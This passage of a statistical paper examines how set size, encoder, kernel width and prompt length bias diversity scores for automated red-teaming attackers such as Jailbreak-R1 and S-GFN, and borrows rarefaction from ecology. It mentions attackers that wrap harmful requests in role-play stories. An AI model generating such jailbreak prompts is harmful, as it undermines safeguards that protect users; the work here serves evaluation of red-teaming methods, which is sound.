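The theorem gives the direction of the change but not its size. For that, the simplest case is one in which prompts of the same type are identical and prompts of different types have similarity 0, so that the Vendi score equals the Hill number of order 1. Statisticians have known since the 1950s that the entropy of a sample is too low on average. With r types and a large n, the shortfall in the log score is about

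$$\frac{r-1}{2n},$$

a formula that Farnia and colleagues trace to the psychologist George Miller. It comes from the curvature of the entropy function. The observed share of type s varies around p<sub>s</sub> with variance p<sub>s</sub>(1 − p<sub>s</sub>)/n. The function −p ln p has second derivative −1/p, so this variation costs (1 − p<sub>s</sub>)/(2n) on average, and summing over r types gives (r − 1)/(2n).

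For 100 equally common types and 200 prompts, the shortfall is 99/400 = 0.2475. The log score drops from ln 100 = 4.605 to 4.358, which corresponds to 78 effective types. The formula is only the leading term of a series, and an exact calculation gives 75 effective types.

That error is larger than the one in the plain count, since 200 prompts contain 87 of the 100 types on average. The sample misses 13 types and makes the others look unequally common, and both effects lower the Hill number of order 1. For a generator with many rare types, the plain count has the larger error. The table compares the even generator with the uneven one from the previous section, in which ten types make up 90% of the output and 90 types share the rest.

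| Measure | Even generator, population value | Even generator, n = 200 | Uneven generator, population value | Uneven generator, n = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count of types | 100 | 87 | 100 | 28 |
| Hill number, order 1 | 100 | 75 | 17.2 | 14.3 |
| Hill number, order 2 | 100 | 67 | 12.3 | 11.7 |

Higher orders are less sensitive to missing rare types, but they are not always less sensitive to set size. When all types are equally common, order 2 has the largest error of the three.

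### The cap from the encoder

With a cosine kernel, the Vendi score can't exceed the smaller of n and d, the number of embedding dimensions. K/n has n eigenvalues and C<sub>n</sub> has d, and their nonzero eigenvalues are the same, so there are at most min(n, d) of them. Entropy is highest when there are min(n, d) nonzero eigenvalues and all are equal, which gives a score of min(n, d). Friedman and Dieng mention this limit for their image experiments, where the embeddings had 2,048 dimensions, so no set of images could score above 2,048.

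Kwon and colleagues used the encoder all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which has 384 dimensions. With this encoder, Jailbreak-R1's 79 successes could have a Vendi score of at most 79, while S-GFN's 976 could score up to 384. Suppose both attackers wrote prompts whose embeddings spread evenly over all 384 dimensions, so that both had a population score of 384. The sample of 79 would then score about 71 and the sample of 976 about 316.

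Those two figures come from an approximation like Miller's. When n is larger than d, the log score of evenly spread embeddings falls below ln d by about (d − 1)/(2n), which is Miller's formula with directions in place of types. When n is smaller than d, the score is capped at n, and its log falls below ln n by about (n − 1)/(2d).

At most d prompts can all have similarity 0 to one another, so with d = 384, a generator with 1,000 unrelated and equally common types would still score no more than 384. If the score levels off as an analyst adds prompts, it may have reached the encoder's limit rather than the generator's.

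A finite d also makes the score practical to compute for large sets, because the analyst can take the eigenvalues of the d-by-d matrix, and the computing time then grows only in proportion to n. A Gaussian kernel, which gives two embeddings x and x′ the similarity exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2σ²), doesn't allow this shortcut, because no finite list of features reproduces it. The computing time grows with n³, and Farnia and colleagues put the practical limit at about 20,000 samples. With a Gaussian kernel, the score's only cap is n.

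### What the convergence bounds guarantee

A rising score might come close to its population value after a few hundred prompts or only after millions. Ospanov and Farnia (2025), in *Do Vendi Scores Converge with Finite Samples?*, derive guarantees from one result about eigenvalues. Every term in the average C<sub>n</sub> has the same fixed size, so the average settles down at a rate of 1/√n whatever the number of dimensions. A classical inequality says that the sorted eigenvalues of two matrices differ by no more than the matrices do. With probability at least 1 − δ, the distance between the sample's list of eigenvalues and the population's is at most

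$$\sqrt{\frac{32\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}.$$

How much this reveals about the score depends on the order q. For order 1 and a kernel with d dimensions, their bound on the error in the log score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{8d\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}\;\ln\!\Big(\frac{nd}{32\ln(2/\delta)}\Big),$$

provided that n is at least 32e² ln(2/δ). At 95% confidence δ is 0.05, so ln(2/δ) is 3.69 and the condition requires 872 prompts. With n = 1,000 and d = 384, the first factor is 3.37 and the second is 8.09, and the bound comes to about 27.

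The log score always lies between 0 and ln 384 = 5.95, so an error bound of 27 is uninformative. The bound falls below 5.95 at about 45,000 prompts and reaches 0.1, an error of about 10% in the score, at about 500 million. Ospanov and Farnia conclude that the number of samples needs to be proportional to d. Strictly, because of the logarithm in their bound, it needs to grow somewhat faster than d.

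The error can be far smaller than the bound. For evenly spread embeddings with the same n and d, the expected shortfall is only about 0.19, and in the paper's image experiments the score under a cosine kernel had nearly levelled off by 5,000 samples. The bound shows that the score eventually converges for any kernel with finitely many dimensions, but a study that scores 1,000 prompts can't cite it as evidence that its own score has converged.

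For order 2 and above, the number of dimensions drops out. The order-2 bound is

$$\Big|\,\mathrm{RKE}_n^{-1/2}-\mathrm{RKE}^{-1/2}\Big|\le\sqrt{\frac{32\ln(2/\delta)}{n}},$$

where RKE<sub>n</sub> is the order-2 Vendi score of the sample and RKE is its population value. This holds for Gaussian kernels too, but it is also loose. At n = 1,000 the right-hand side is 0.34. A sample score of 20 would then be compatible with any population value above about 3, and narrowing the range to within 10% would take about a million prompts.

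### Rare types and the Gaussian kernel

For order 1 with a Gaussian kernel, Ospanov and Farnia give no guarantee, and in their experiments the score was still rising at 20,000 samples. A better proof would not remove the difficulty. Suppose, as before, that ten common types make up 90% of the output, but now let the number of rare types in the remaining 10% vary. Assume again that different types have similarity 0. A narrow Gaussian kernel comes close to this, but a cosine kernel in 384 dimensions cannot give 10,000 types similarity 0 to one another.

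| Rare types | Order 1, population value | Order 1, n = 1,000 | Order 2, population value | Order 2, n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 17.2 | 16.3 | 12.3 | 12.2 |
| 10,000 | 27.6 | 17.3 | 12.3 | 12.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 43.8 | 17.3 | 12.3 | 12.2 |

A sample of 1,000 prompts contains about 100 rare ones, nearly all different from one another, whether the population has 10,000 rare types or a million. Samples from the two populations look alike, so no calculation on them could reliably distinguish a population score of 28 from one of 44. Each tenfold increase in the number of rare types adds 0.23 to the log of the population's score, without limit. At order 2, rare types barely affect the score, because squaring a tiny share makes it negligible.

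Comparing at equal n does not fully solve this problem for order 1. At n = 1,000, a generator with 20 equally common types scores 19.8, while the generator with a million rare types scores 17.3. With unlimited prompts, they would score 20 and 43.8, reversing the ranking.

Ospanov and Farnia's remedy is the truncated Vendi score. It keeps only the t largest eigenvalues, adds up what the others held, and shares that amount equally among the t it kept:

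$$\lambda_i^{\text{trunc}}=\lambda_i+\frac{1-(\lambda_1+\dots+\lambda_t)}{t},\qquad i=1,\dots,t.$$

The score is then the usual exponential of the entropy. For example, if the eigenvalues are 0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05, the ordinary Vendi score is 4.2. With t = 3, the kept eigenvalues become 0.57, 0.27 and 0.17, and the truncated score is 2.6.

Truncation makes any kernel behave as if it had t dimensions, so the order-1 bound applies with t in place of d. Ospanov and Farnia's general theorem for truncated scores gives no information at order 1, because it raises both scores to the power 0. Ospanov and Farnia also show that two common shortcuts for large sets, the Nyström method and random Fourier features, in effect estimate a truncated score. A paper that uses either one should therefore report the setting that corresponds to t.

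The truncated score converges to a different population value, which leaves out the rare directions that made convergence slow. Ospanov and Farnia use t = 10,000 in their experiments, but truncation has no effect on a set with fewer than t prompts, because such a set has no eigenvalues beyond the first t to remove. For prompt sets of 79 and 976, t would have to be below 79 to affect both. Even with t = 10, the guarantee is not useful at n = 1,000, because the bound of 2.4 exceeds the largest possible log score, ln 10 = 2.3.

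### The earlier claim of a 1/√n rate

Friedman and Dieng had already addressed convergence when they introduced the score, and their answer was more reassuring. They state that the Vendi score approaches its population value at a rate proportional to 1/√n. For this they rely on a theorem by Francis Bach in *Information Theory with Kernel Methods* (2022). They take the sample's log score Ĥ to be at most 1/√n below the population's log score H, which gives

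$$e^{H}-e^{\hat H}\;\le\;e^{H}-e^{H-1/\sqrt n}.$$

Their last line simplifies the right-hand side to e<sup>H</sup>(1 − 1/√n). That is a slip, because the correct result is

$$e^{H}\big(1-e^{-1/\sqrt n}\big)\;\le\;\frac{e^{H}}{\sqrt n}.$$

At n = 1,000, the printed expression allows an error of 97% of the population value, and this rises towards 100% as n increases. The corrected expression allows an error of 3.1%, which shrinks at the claimed rate, so the mistake does not affect the conclusion.

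The 3.1% is still not a usable error margin, because the first step drops the constants from Bach's theorem. His bound on the expected error in the log score is

$$\frac{1+c\,(8\ln n)^2}{n\alpha}+\frac{17}{\sqrt n}\big(2\sqrt c+\ln n\big),$$

where c depends on the kernel and α is a lower limit on the density of the data, so the generator must reach every part of the space with at least some minimum density. The piece 17 ln n/√n contains neither constant, and at n = 1,000 it already comes to 3.7, or a factor of about 40 in the score. It falls to 0.1 only at around 7 million prompts.

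The number of samples needed for a given accuracy also depends on the kernel's width, σ. For one family of smooth kernels in d dimensions, Bach finds that this number grows in proportion to σ<sup>−d</sup>, so halving the width in ten dimensions multiplies it by about 1,000. Ospanov and Farnia caution that Bach's bound may guarantee nothing at the set sizes typical for Vendi scores.

### An exact formula for order 2

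At order 2 the effect of set size has a simple formula, and correcting for it takes one line of arithmetic. The order-2 Vendi score is one divided by the sum of the squared eigenvalues of K/n, and that sum equals the sum of the squared entries of K/n. The matrix K has n ones on its diagonal and n(n − 1) entries for pairs of different prompts, so

$$\frac{1}{\mathrm{RKE}_n}=\frac{1}{n^2}\Big(n+\sum_{i\ne j}k_{ij}^2\Big).$$

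As with pairwise distances, every k<sub>ij</sub>² has the same expectation, E[k²]. The expected inverse score is therefore

$$\mathbb E\Big[\frac{1}{\mathrm{RKE}_n}\Big]=\frac1n+\Big(1-\frac1n\Big)\mathbb E[k^2].$$

As n grows, this approaches E[k²], and the population value is 1/E[k²]. Suppose that E[k²] = 0.05, which makes the population value 20.

| n | Expected inverse score | Corresponding score |
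|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.0975 | 10.3 |
| 100 | 0.0595 | 16.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.05095 | 19.6 |
| Unlimited | 0.05 | 20 |

(The average score is slightly higher than the last column, because the average of a set of numbers is never below the reciprocal of their average inverse.)

Writing R for the population value, the formula rearranges to a score of about

$$\frac{nR}{n+R-1}.$$

A sample of R − 1 prompts thus gives half the population value, and the score is within 10% of the population value once n reaches about 9(R − 1). The number of prompts needed depends on how varied the generator is, so 200 prompts are plenty if R is 5 but far too few if R is 200.

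Unequal set sizes can therefore reverse a ranking. An attacker with a population value of 60 and 79 successes would score about 34, while one with a population value of 40 and 976 successes would score about 38 and look more diverse. At equal n this can't happen on average, because nR/(n + R − 1) always rises with R. At order 1, equal n doesn't guarantee the correct ranking on average, as the generator with a million rare types showed.

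Neuroscientists use the same quantity under another name. The participation ratio measures how many dimensions the activity of a group of neurons occupies, and for embeddings of length 1 it equals the order-2 Vendi score if the analyst does not subtract the mean first. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, find that its expected inverse is approximately

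$$\frac1P+\frac1Q+\frac1\gamma,$$

where P is the number of stimuli, Q the number of recorded neurons and γ the true value. They compare this to electrical resistances in parallel, where the smallest has the most influence. In red-teaming, prompts take the place of stimuli. The term 1/Q arises because an experiment records only some of the neurons in a brain region, and it drops out when the analyst uses all the dimensions of a fixed encoder.

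### Removing the bias

The bias at order 2 comes entirely from the diagonal, where each prompt is paired with itself. Averaging k² over pairs of different prompts avoids it:

$$U=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}k_{ij}^2.$$

Every term has expectation E[k²], so U is an unbiased estimate of the inverse population value for any n ≥ 2. This is the simplest case of Chun and colleagues' method, which averages only over combinations of different stimuli and different neurons.

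A reader who has only a published score and its n can make the same correction without the prompts. Solving the formula for U and taking the reciprocal gives

$$\frac1U=\frac{(n-1)\,\mathrm{RKE}_n}{n-\mathrm{RKE}_n}.$$

*One Tool, One Taste?* (2026), a paper on vibe coding (building software by describing it to an AI), reports an order-2 score of 12.0 for 73 websites under a cosine kernel. The correction raises this to 12.0 × 72/61, or about 14.2. The original score is the right one for describing those 73 sites, but the corrected score better estimates what the process behind them would produce with unlimited sites. The score also depended on how much of each page the analysis included. The shallowest crop gave 16.3, which the correction raises to 20.7, so the gap between the two analyses widens from 4.3 to 6.5. Comparing uncorrected scores at equal n therefore preserves the ranking but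 understates the differences.

The correction removes the bias from the inverse score, but taking the reciprocal to get the score itself brings back a small upward bias. Chun and colleagues consider this bias negligible next to the one that the correction removes. It is not negligible when U is close to 0 and depends on a few similar pairs, as with the single matching pair among Jailbreak-R1's labelled successes. This is usually less of a problem with embeddings, because most pairs have a similarity well above 0 and all of them contribute to the average.

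High similarities also make the correction small. In Tava's experiment, the untrained attacker's prompts for the same request had an average similarity of 0.78. The average of k² is at least the square of the average of k, which is 0.61 here, so the order-2 population value can't be much above 1.6. Eight prompts should score about 1.5 on average. The score barely depends on set size in that case, but it is also hard to use it to distinguish a varied attacker from a repetitive one.

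## Experiments: varying the set size and the encoder

The bounds on the Vendi score are too loose to show how far it falls short at a given set size. Anyone with enough data can measure the shortfall by drawing random samples of increasing size from one source, scoring each sample and plotting the scores against n. Where the curve is flat, the score no longer depends on set size.

### Scores at increasing set sizes

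Ospanov and Farnia plotted such curves for up to 20,000 items from each of four sources: ImageNet (photographs of many kinds of objects), FFHQ (portraits), Kinetics (video clips) and 400,000 paragraphs that GPT-4 wrote about 100 countries. On ImageNet, with a 768-dimensional encoder, the Vendi score had almost levelled off by 5,000 images with a cosine kernel but was still rising substantially at 20,000 with a Gaussian kernel. The order-2 score had nearly levelled off before 10,000 images with either kernel.

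The paragraphs about countries, encoded with a 3,072-dimensional text encoder, showed the same contrast. The cosine score levelled off quickly, while the Gaussian score was still rising at 20,000 paragraphs. Of the four sources, this one is closest to a prompt set, but its paragraphs all come from a fixed list of 100 topics. Scores might take longer to level off for prompts from an attacker that chooses its own topics.

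Ospanov and Farnia also give exact scores for two image generators, DALL-E 3 and SDXL, working from MS-COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs. The kernel was evidently Gaussian, because one of the shortcuts they tested on the same images works only for that general kind of kernel.

| n | DALL-E 3, order 1 | SDXL, order 1 | DALL-E 3, order 2 | SDXL, order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 239.9 | 187.2 | 13.47 | 10.65 |
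| 4,000 | 315.4 | 236.5 | 13.51 | 10.70 |
| 6,000 | 357.2 | 264.8 | 13.56 | 10.70 |
| 8,000 | 392.4 | 289.1 | 13.56 | 10.71 |
| 10,000 | not given | 304.4 | not given | 10.72 |

Increasing the set from 2,000 to 8,000 images raises the order-1 score by 64% for DALL-E 3 and by 54% for SDXL, but raises the order-2 scores by less than 1%. At order 1, DALL-E 3 scores higher than SDXL at every set size listed in the table for both. Unequal set sizes can reverse this ranking, since 6,000 SDXL images score 265 and 2,000 DALL-E 3 images score 240.

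The small rise at order 2 is about what the exact formula predicts. Correcting each order-2 score in the table for set size gives between 13.55 and 13.59 for DALL-E 3 and between 10.70 and 10.73 for SDXL, with no clear trend in n. The formula can therefore be used to estimate order-2 scores at set sizes that nobody measured, but no such formula exists for order 1. With 79 images each, DALL-E 3 should score about 11.7 at order 2 and SDXL about 9.5. With 20 each, they should score about 8.3 and 7.2.

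Farnia and colleagues repeated the measurement with five or ten independent samples at each size, so a rising curve is unlikely to be an accident of one sample. With a Gaussian kernel, the average score kept rising up to 20,000 images on ImageNet, FFHQ and MS-COCO. The curves also rose for photographs of bedrooms and animal faces. They also ran simulations with 1,024, 4,096 or 16,384 equally common types, where the correct score is known. The score fell further short of the true number as the number of types grew. On average, 20,000 draws from 16,384 equally common types give about 10,200 effective types, which is 38% too few.

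Set size may also explain a discrepancy between two of the paper's tables. The ImageNet images score 2,534 in one and 1,748 in the other, but their order-2 scores are almost the same (36.8 and 36.4). Neither table gives the set size. A smaller sample in the second table would produce this pattern, although the tables may also have used different parts of ImageNet.

Most of this evidence comes from image sets much larger than a typical prompt set. The smallest n in the DALL-E 3 and SDXL table is twice S-GFN's 976 successes and 25 times Jailbreak-R1's 79. The measurements confirm that the order-1 score can rise steeply with n, but they don't show how steeply it rises between 79 and 976 prompts.

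### When a ranking survives

A score can change greatly with n while the ranking stays the same. Farnia and colleagues found that real images scored higher than the output of every generator they tested, at every matched size, on all four collections. The real images also scored at least as high as the generated ones with three other encoders, and higher with a cosine kernel.

Liiv, Soodla and colleagues (2026), in *Training with synthetic data for drone detection in thermal imagery*, also report that set size did not affect their ranking of image collections for training drone detectors, which ranged from 100 images to nearly 40,000. The synthetic images had a much higher Vendi score than the real thermal images, and their backgrounds were far more varied, since backgrounds tend to wash out in real thermal images. When Liiv and colleagues cropped the images to the drones alone, the synthetic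 and real sets scored about the same. A different sample could therefore easily change a ranking based on the crops, but should be unlikely to change one based on the whole images.

At order 1, a ranking at equal n can change with n if the curves cross, as in the earlier example with a million rare types. Even if they don't cross, the size of the lead depends on n. DALL-E 3's lead over SDXL grows from 28% at 2,000 images to 36% at 8,000, so a claim that one generator is "28% more diverse" should include the set size.

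When set sizes differ, the ranking holds only if the lead is larger than the growth of the lower curve between the two sizes. SDXL's score grows by 26% from 2,000 images to 4,000 and by 41% from 2,000 to 6,000. DALL-E 3's 28% lead at 2,000 images is therefore just large enough to preserve the ranking when SDXL has twice as many images, but not when it has three times as many. By comparison, S-GFN has 12 times as many successes as Jailbreak-R1.

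These comparisons assume random samples. If a researcher picks 100 items to cover as many kinds as possible, those items will usually score higher than 100 random items from the same source. They can also score higher than 100 random items from a more varied source and still score lower than larger random samples from it.

The order of the score can matter more than n. Farnia and colleagues report scores at orders 1 and 2 for six generators trained on ImageNet. A latent diffusion model ranks first at order 2 and fifth at order 1, while another diffusion model, ADM, ranks first at order 1 and fourth at order 2. The rank correlation between the two lists is −0.03, on a scale from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. A researcher who tried both orders and reported only one could present either model as the most diverse of the six.

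### Graph entropy is almost fixed by n

The tool emb-diversity, from Su and colleagues, has three default measures: mean pairwise distance, the Vendi score and graph entropy. To compute graph entropy, take each text's distances to all the others, divide them by their total so that they add up to 1, and calculate the entropy of the result. Then add up the entropies of all n texts:

$$G=-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j\ne i}p_{ij}\ln p_{ij},\qquad p_{ij}=\frac{d_{ij}}{\sum_{k\ne i}d_{ik}},$$

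where d<sub>ij</sub> is the distance between texts i and j. Each text has n − 1 distances, so its entropy is at most ln(n − 1), which it reaches when all the distances are equal. The total can't exceed n ln(n − 1).

Su and colleagues' results all lie close to this ceiling. Each row of the table compares two sets of the same size.

| Sets compared | n | Ceiling | Less varied set | More varied set |
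|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four related or four unrelated languages | 4 | 4.39 | 4.0 | 4.3 |
| Recordings of two or five speakers | 327 | 1,892.3 | 1,847.9 | 1,875.9 |
| Essays by models or people, style encoder | 826 | 5,546.9 | 5,319.6 | 5,369.2 |
| Essays by models or people, semantic encoder | 826 | 5,546.9 | 5,538.9 | 5,539.1 |
| Lines from news alone or from four sources | 1,000 | 6,906.8 | 6,898.4 | 6,902.2 |

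Replacing 1,000 lines of news with a mixture from four sources raises graph entropy by 3.8. Adding one more line to a set of 1,000 raises the ceiling by 7.9. A set of 1,001 news lines would therefore probably score higher than the 1,000-line mixture, although the mixture's Vendi score is more than twice as high (203 against 90).

Graph entropy also doesn't depend on the overall scale of the distances. Doubling every distance leaves each p<sub>ij</sub> unchanged, so four prompts that are all equally far apart reach the maximum whether they are near-copies or unrelated. This may be why the measure sometimes gives a different result from the other two defaults. Mixing abstracts of scientific papers into the news lines lowered graph entropy from 6,898.4 to 6,897.5, while the Vendi score rose from 90 to 138 and the mean distance from 0.81 to 0.92.

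Su and colleagues made graph entropy a default because it did well in their benchmark of diversity measures. It can do well in such a test if the sets are the same size, because even tiny differences in entropy can rank them correctly. For comparing sets of different sizes, the average shortfall per text, ln(n − 1) − G/n, is better because it removes most of the dependence on n. For the essays, this shortfall is about 0.01 for both people and models with the semantic encoder. With the style encoder, it is 0.22 for people and 0.28 for models.

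Nine language-technology researchers tried the tool, and one said the documentation gave little guidance on whether a difference between datasets is meaningful. Su and colleagues have since added a section on interpreting the scores. To interpret graph entropy, a user also needs to know its maximum possible value.

### Changing the encoder

The essays also show how much a comparison can depend on the encoder. Su and colleagues scored 826 essays by people and 826 by language models, on the same topics, with one encoder that represents meaning and another that represents writing style.

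| Measure | Meaning, people | Meaning, models | Style, people | Style, models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendi score | 89.0 | 83.8 | 3.3 | 1.57 |
| Mean pairwise distance | 0.825 | 0.824 | 0.348 | 0.089 |

The two groups' essays are about equally varied in meaning, which makes sense because they wrote on the same topics, but the people's essays have twice the Vendi score when compared by style. Neither encoder is wrong, since one measures meaning and the other measures style. Similarly, two red-team attackers might ask for equally varied harmful things while one always phrases its requests the same way.

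The encoder also affects how much set size matters. With the style encoder, the model-written essays have an average similarity of 0.91, so their order-2 population value is at most about 1.2, and a handful of essays is enough to come close to it. With the semantic encoder, the average similarity is only about 0.18, so the population value can be far higher, and it may take many more essays to come close to it.

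Different encoders for meaning can also give very different scores. In *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) studied debate, in which several copies of a language model read each other's answers and revise their own. They argue that this makes the final answers more alike across runs. Their version gives each copy a different way of thinking and shows it only the answers least similar to its own. They had a model propose scientific ideas for 300 keywords, ran each method 15 times per keyword, and scored the ideas in groups of five, so the highest possible Vendi score was 5.

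| Method | MiniLM | Jina v3 | Qwen3 | BGE base | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, one answer | 2.54 | 2.20 | 2.33 | 1.66 | 1.91 |
| One model revising its answer | 2.59 | 2.29 | 2.44 | 1.69 | 1.97 |
| Best of five answers, no debate | 2.58 | 2.22 | 2.34 | 1.67 | 1.94 |
| Standard debate | 2.47 | 2.17 | 2.36 | 1.63 | 1.89 |
| Debate between expert personas | 2.61 | 2.24 | 2.45 | 1.69 | 1.96 |
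| The new method | 3.04 | 2.65 | 2.76 | 1.86 | 2.36 |

The highest score with the BGE encoder, 1.86, is below the lowest with MiniLM, 2.47, so someone who scored the new method with BGE and standard debate with MiniLM would rank them the wrong way round. But the rankings from different encoders agree well. The other four encoders' rank correlations with MiniLM range from 0.83 to 1.00 and average 0.93.

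Despite the average correlation of 0.93, the encoders disagree about one of the paper's main claims, that debate reduces diversity. Standard debate comes last with four of the encoders, but with Qwen3 it comes fourth, ahead of both the single answer and the best of five. The evidence for this claim from this benchmark therefore depends partly on the encoder. The new method comes first with all five encoders, by 10% to 20% over the runner-up, so its lead doesn't depend on which of them is used. The high average correlation is good support for large differences like this one, but only weak support for small ones.

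Nguyen and colleagues also checked the new method's lead against human judgement. For 40 tasks, annotators compared five answers from the new method with five from standard debate, and judged the new method's set more diverse in 35. The new method's set had the higher Vendi score in 38, and the score matched the annotators' judgement on 88% of the tasks. This supports using the score for differences of that size, but it doesn't test the close cases on which the encoders give different results.

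The table also helps in interpreting the earlier red-teaming figures, a mean distance of 0.48 for S-GFN with MiniLM and 0.22 for Tava's untrained attacker with a larger BGE model. In the table's first row, MiniLM and BGE base give the same ideas Vendi scores of 2.54 and 1.66. Five equally similar texts would have those scores at distances of 0.32 and 0.14. Changing the encoder alone can therefore more than double the distance, and the two red-teaming figures differ by about the same factor.

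A Vendi score does not count the types that a person would recognise. Su and colleagues used a voice encoder to score recordings of 327 sentences. The score was 12.6 when two speakers shared the sentences and 26.5 when five did. These scores put the sets in the right order but were far higher than the number of speakers. The encoder places recordings of one speaker near each other but not at the same point, so differences within a speaker add to the score.

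### Kernel width and embedding dimension

With a Gaussian kernel, the analyst also has to choose the width σ. For embeddings of length 1, the kernel depends only on the cosine similarity:

$$k=\exp\!\Big(-\frac{1-\cos(u,v)}{\sigma^2}\Big).$$

Eight prompts that all have a cosine similarity of 0.78 to one another, the average for Tava's untrained attacker, have a Vendi score of 2.4 with a cosine kernel. With a Gaussian kernel, the score is 2.2 at σ = 1, 4.3 at σ = 0.6 and 8.0 at σ = 0.2, the last being the score for eight completely unrelated prompts.

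Ospanov and Farnia describe the same effect on ImageNet. With σ at 20 or 30, the score counted redundant images as distinct and levelled off slowly. With σ at 60, samples of 100 and 1,000 images scored almost the same. A flat curve may therefore only mean that the kernel is too wide to register most differences. Cosine kernels can also miss differences. When Ospanov and Farnia made small changes to the variety of a generator's output, the cosine score stayed nearly constant.

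σ is measured in the encoder's units of distance, so its value means little unless the encoder is known. Farnia and colleagues used 35 with one image encoder and 8 or 9 with three others, while Ospanov and Farnia used 0.6 for the paragraphs about countries. Researchers who use a Gaussian kernel should report σ and whether they scaled the embeddings to length 1. They should also choose σ before comparing the methods, since a different σ can change both the scores and the effect of set size.

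The number of embedding dimensions mainly affects how many items are needed for a cosine score to level off. On ImageNet, the score levelled off at about 5,000 images with 768 dimensions, or about 6.5 images per dimension. At the same ratio, an encoder with 384 dimensions, such as MiniLM, would need about 2,500 prompts, which is more than S-GFN and Jailbreak-R1 produced combined. This is a rough guide, because embeddings rarely use all their dimensions equally. More dimensions also do not mean higher scores, since MiniLM has the fewest dimensions of the five encoders in the debate study and gives the highest scores.

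### Long prompts

Most encoders cut off text beyond a maximum length. This matters in red-teaming when an attacker puts a long, fixed role-play story before each harmful request. If the story fills the encoder's limit, all the prompts get the same embedding and the Vendi score is 1, however varied the requests are.

Emb-diversity can get around this by splitting a long text into chunks, embedding each one and averaging the results. Averaging keeps some of the variety between prompts but understates it. Suppose each prompt has five chunks, four from the shared story and one with the request, and different chunks have similarity 0. Two prompts with unrelated requests then have a similarity of 0.8, and the order-2 Vendi score can't rise above about 1.6, no matter how many different requests there are. If the analyst embeds only the requests, their similarity is 0 and a set of 100 scores 100.

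Length can also affect scores when no text is cut off, as in Tava's experiment. Su and colleagues used only lines of 201 to 300 characters in their mixtures of text sources so that long texts would not distort the comparison, but they did not measure how large the distortion would have been. Nguyen and colleagues repeated their quality comparison with answer length limited and found nearly the same ranking, but they report no such check for diversity.

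Embedding the request separately from the story is like cropping the thermal images to the drones. In both cases, measuring the whole item and measuring only the part can lead to opposite conclusions about diversity. The extra variety in the synthetic scenes, for example, came almost entirely from the backgrounds. Similarly, an attacker that wraps the same few requests in many different stories would look varied when whole prompts are embedded but repetitive when only the requests are.

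## Rarefaction: how ecologists compare samples of unequal size

Ecologists have long had to compare samples of unequal size, because different hauls of a net bring up different numbers of animals. Sanders (1968), in *Marine benthic diversity*, studied bivalves and bristle worms from soft sea floors that differed in latitude, depth, temperature and salinity. Many of the diversity indexes Sanders tried on these data changed markedly with sample size. Sanders therefore used rarefaction, which estimates how many species each haul would have contained if it had been smaller, so that hauls can be compared at a common number of animals.

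Dividing the number of types by the number of prompts does not correct for unequal sample sizes. Gotelli, Chao and Colwell (2024), in *Measuring and Estimating Species Richness, Taxonomic and Phylogenetic Diversity*, warn that such ratios grossly overestimate the richness of small samples. For example, a generator with 50 equally common types yields about 32 types in 50 prompts and 49 in 200, so its ratio falls from 0.64 to 0.25 with no change in the generator.

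### Hurlbert's exact formula

Sanders's method was approximate. It kept each species at its original percentage and, after allotting the common species their share of the smaller sample, counted every remaining animal as a separate species. Hurlbert (1971), in *The Nonconcept of Species Diversity*, tested the method on five made-up collections and found that it overestimated the number of species by 12% to 53% in four of them.

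Hurlbert replaced it with an exact count. Suppose that a prompt set has n prompts, n<sub>s</sub> of them of type s, and that someone draws m of the n at random without replacement. Write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a. There are C(n, m) possible subsamples, and C(n − n<sub>s</sub>, m) of them contain no prompt of type s. The expected number of types in the subsample is therefore

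$$E(S_m)=\sum_s\left[1-\frac{C(n-n_s,\,m)}{C(n,\,m)}\right].$$

Take ten prompts in four clusters, and reduce them to five. There are 252 ways to choose five prompts from ten.

| Cluster | Prompts | Subsamples that miss it | Chance of appearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 1 | 0.996 |
| Second | 3 | 21 | 0.917 |
| Third | 1 | 126 | 0.500 |
| Fourth | 1 | 126 | 0.500 |

The chances add up to an expected 2.91 clusters. If a second attacker produced only five prompts, in three clusters, the first attacker would lead by 4 to 3 on raw counts. At five prompts each, the two would be nearly equal, at 2.91 and 3.

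Repeated random sampling can give nearly the same answer as Hurlbert's formula. The *Species Diversity* module of EcoSim, a program for ecologists, repeatedly draws random subsamples the size of the smaller sample and reports the mean and variance. Hurlbert's formula gives the average over all possible subsamples, so it adds no random error of its own. It also gives an unbiased estimate of S(m), the expected number of types in m new prompts from the generator.

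The formula can sometimes show which set is more varied even when the cluster sizes are unknown. S-GFN's 976 successes fell into 107 clusters and Jailbreak-R1's 79 into 78. For a given number of clusters, the expected count in a subsample is highest when the clusters are as equal in size as possible, which here means nine or ten prompts each. Even then, 79 random successes from S-GFN would fall into only about 58 clusters on average. Jailbreak-R1's successes are therefore more varied by this measure when the samples are equal in size. The calculation keeps the cluster labels from the full set, and clustering 79 prompts afresh could move some boundaries, but the changes would have to be large to close a gap of 20 clusters.

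### Two generators whose curves cross

Hurlbert cautioned that comparing collections at one sample size supports only limited conclusions, because one collection can have more species in small samples and the other in large ones. He recommended plotting the whole curve of expected species against sample size. The statistician Udny Yule had met the same difficulty when comparing authors' vocabularies. An author who uses twice as many different words as another in passages of equal length does not necessarily have twice the vocabulary.

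Suppose generator A produces 50 equally common types of prompt. Half of generator B's prompts belong to one type, and the rest are divided evenly among 500 others, each making up one prompt in a thousand. The table gives the expected number of types and the Hill numbers of orders 1 and 2.

| | A, n = 50 | B, n = 50 | A, n = 200 | B, n = 200 | A, unlimited | B, unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
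| Types (order 0) | 32 | 25 | 49 | 92 | 50 | 501 |
| Order 1 | 28.4 | 9.8 | 43.9 | 18.7 | 50 | 44.7 |
| Order 2 | 25.3 | 3.8 | 40.2 | 3.9 | 50 | 4.0 |

In a sample of 50 prompts, A has more types of attack than B, but in a sample of 200, B has nearly twice as many as A. The curves cross at about 83 prompts. Both rankings are correct, and which one matters to a developer depends on how many prompts they can examine. Neither comparison alone shows that B has ten times as many types as A.

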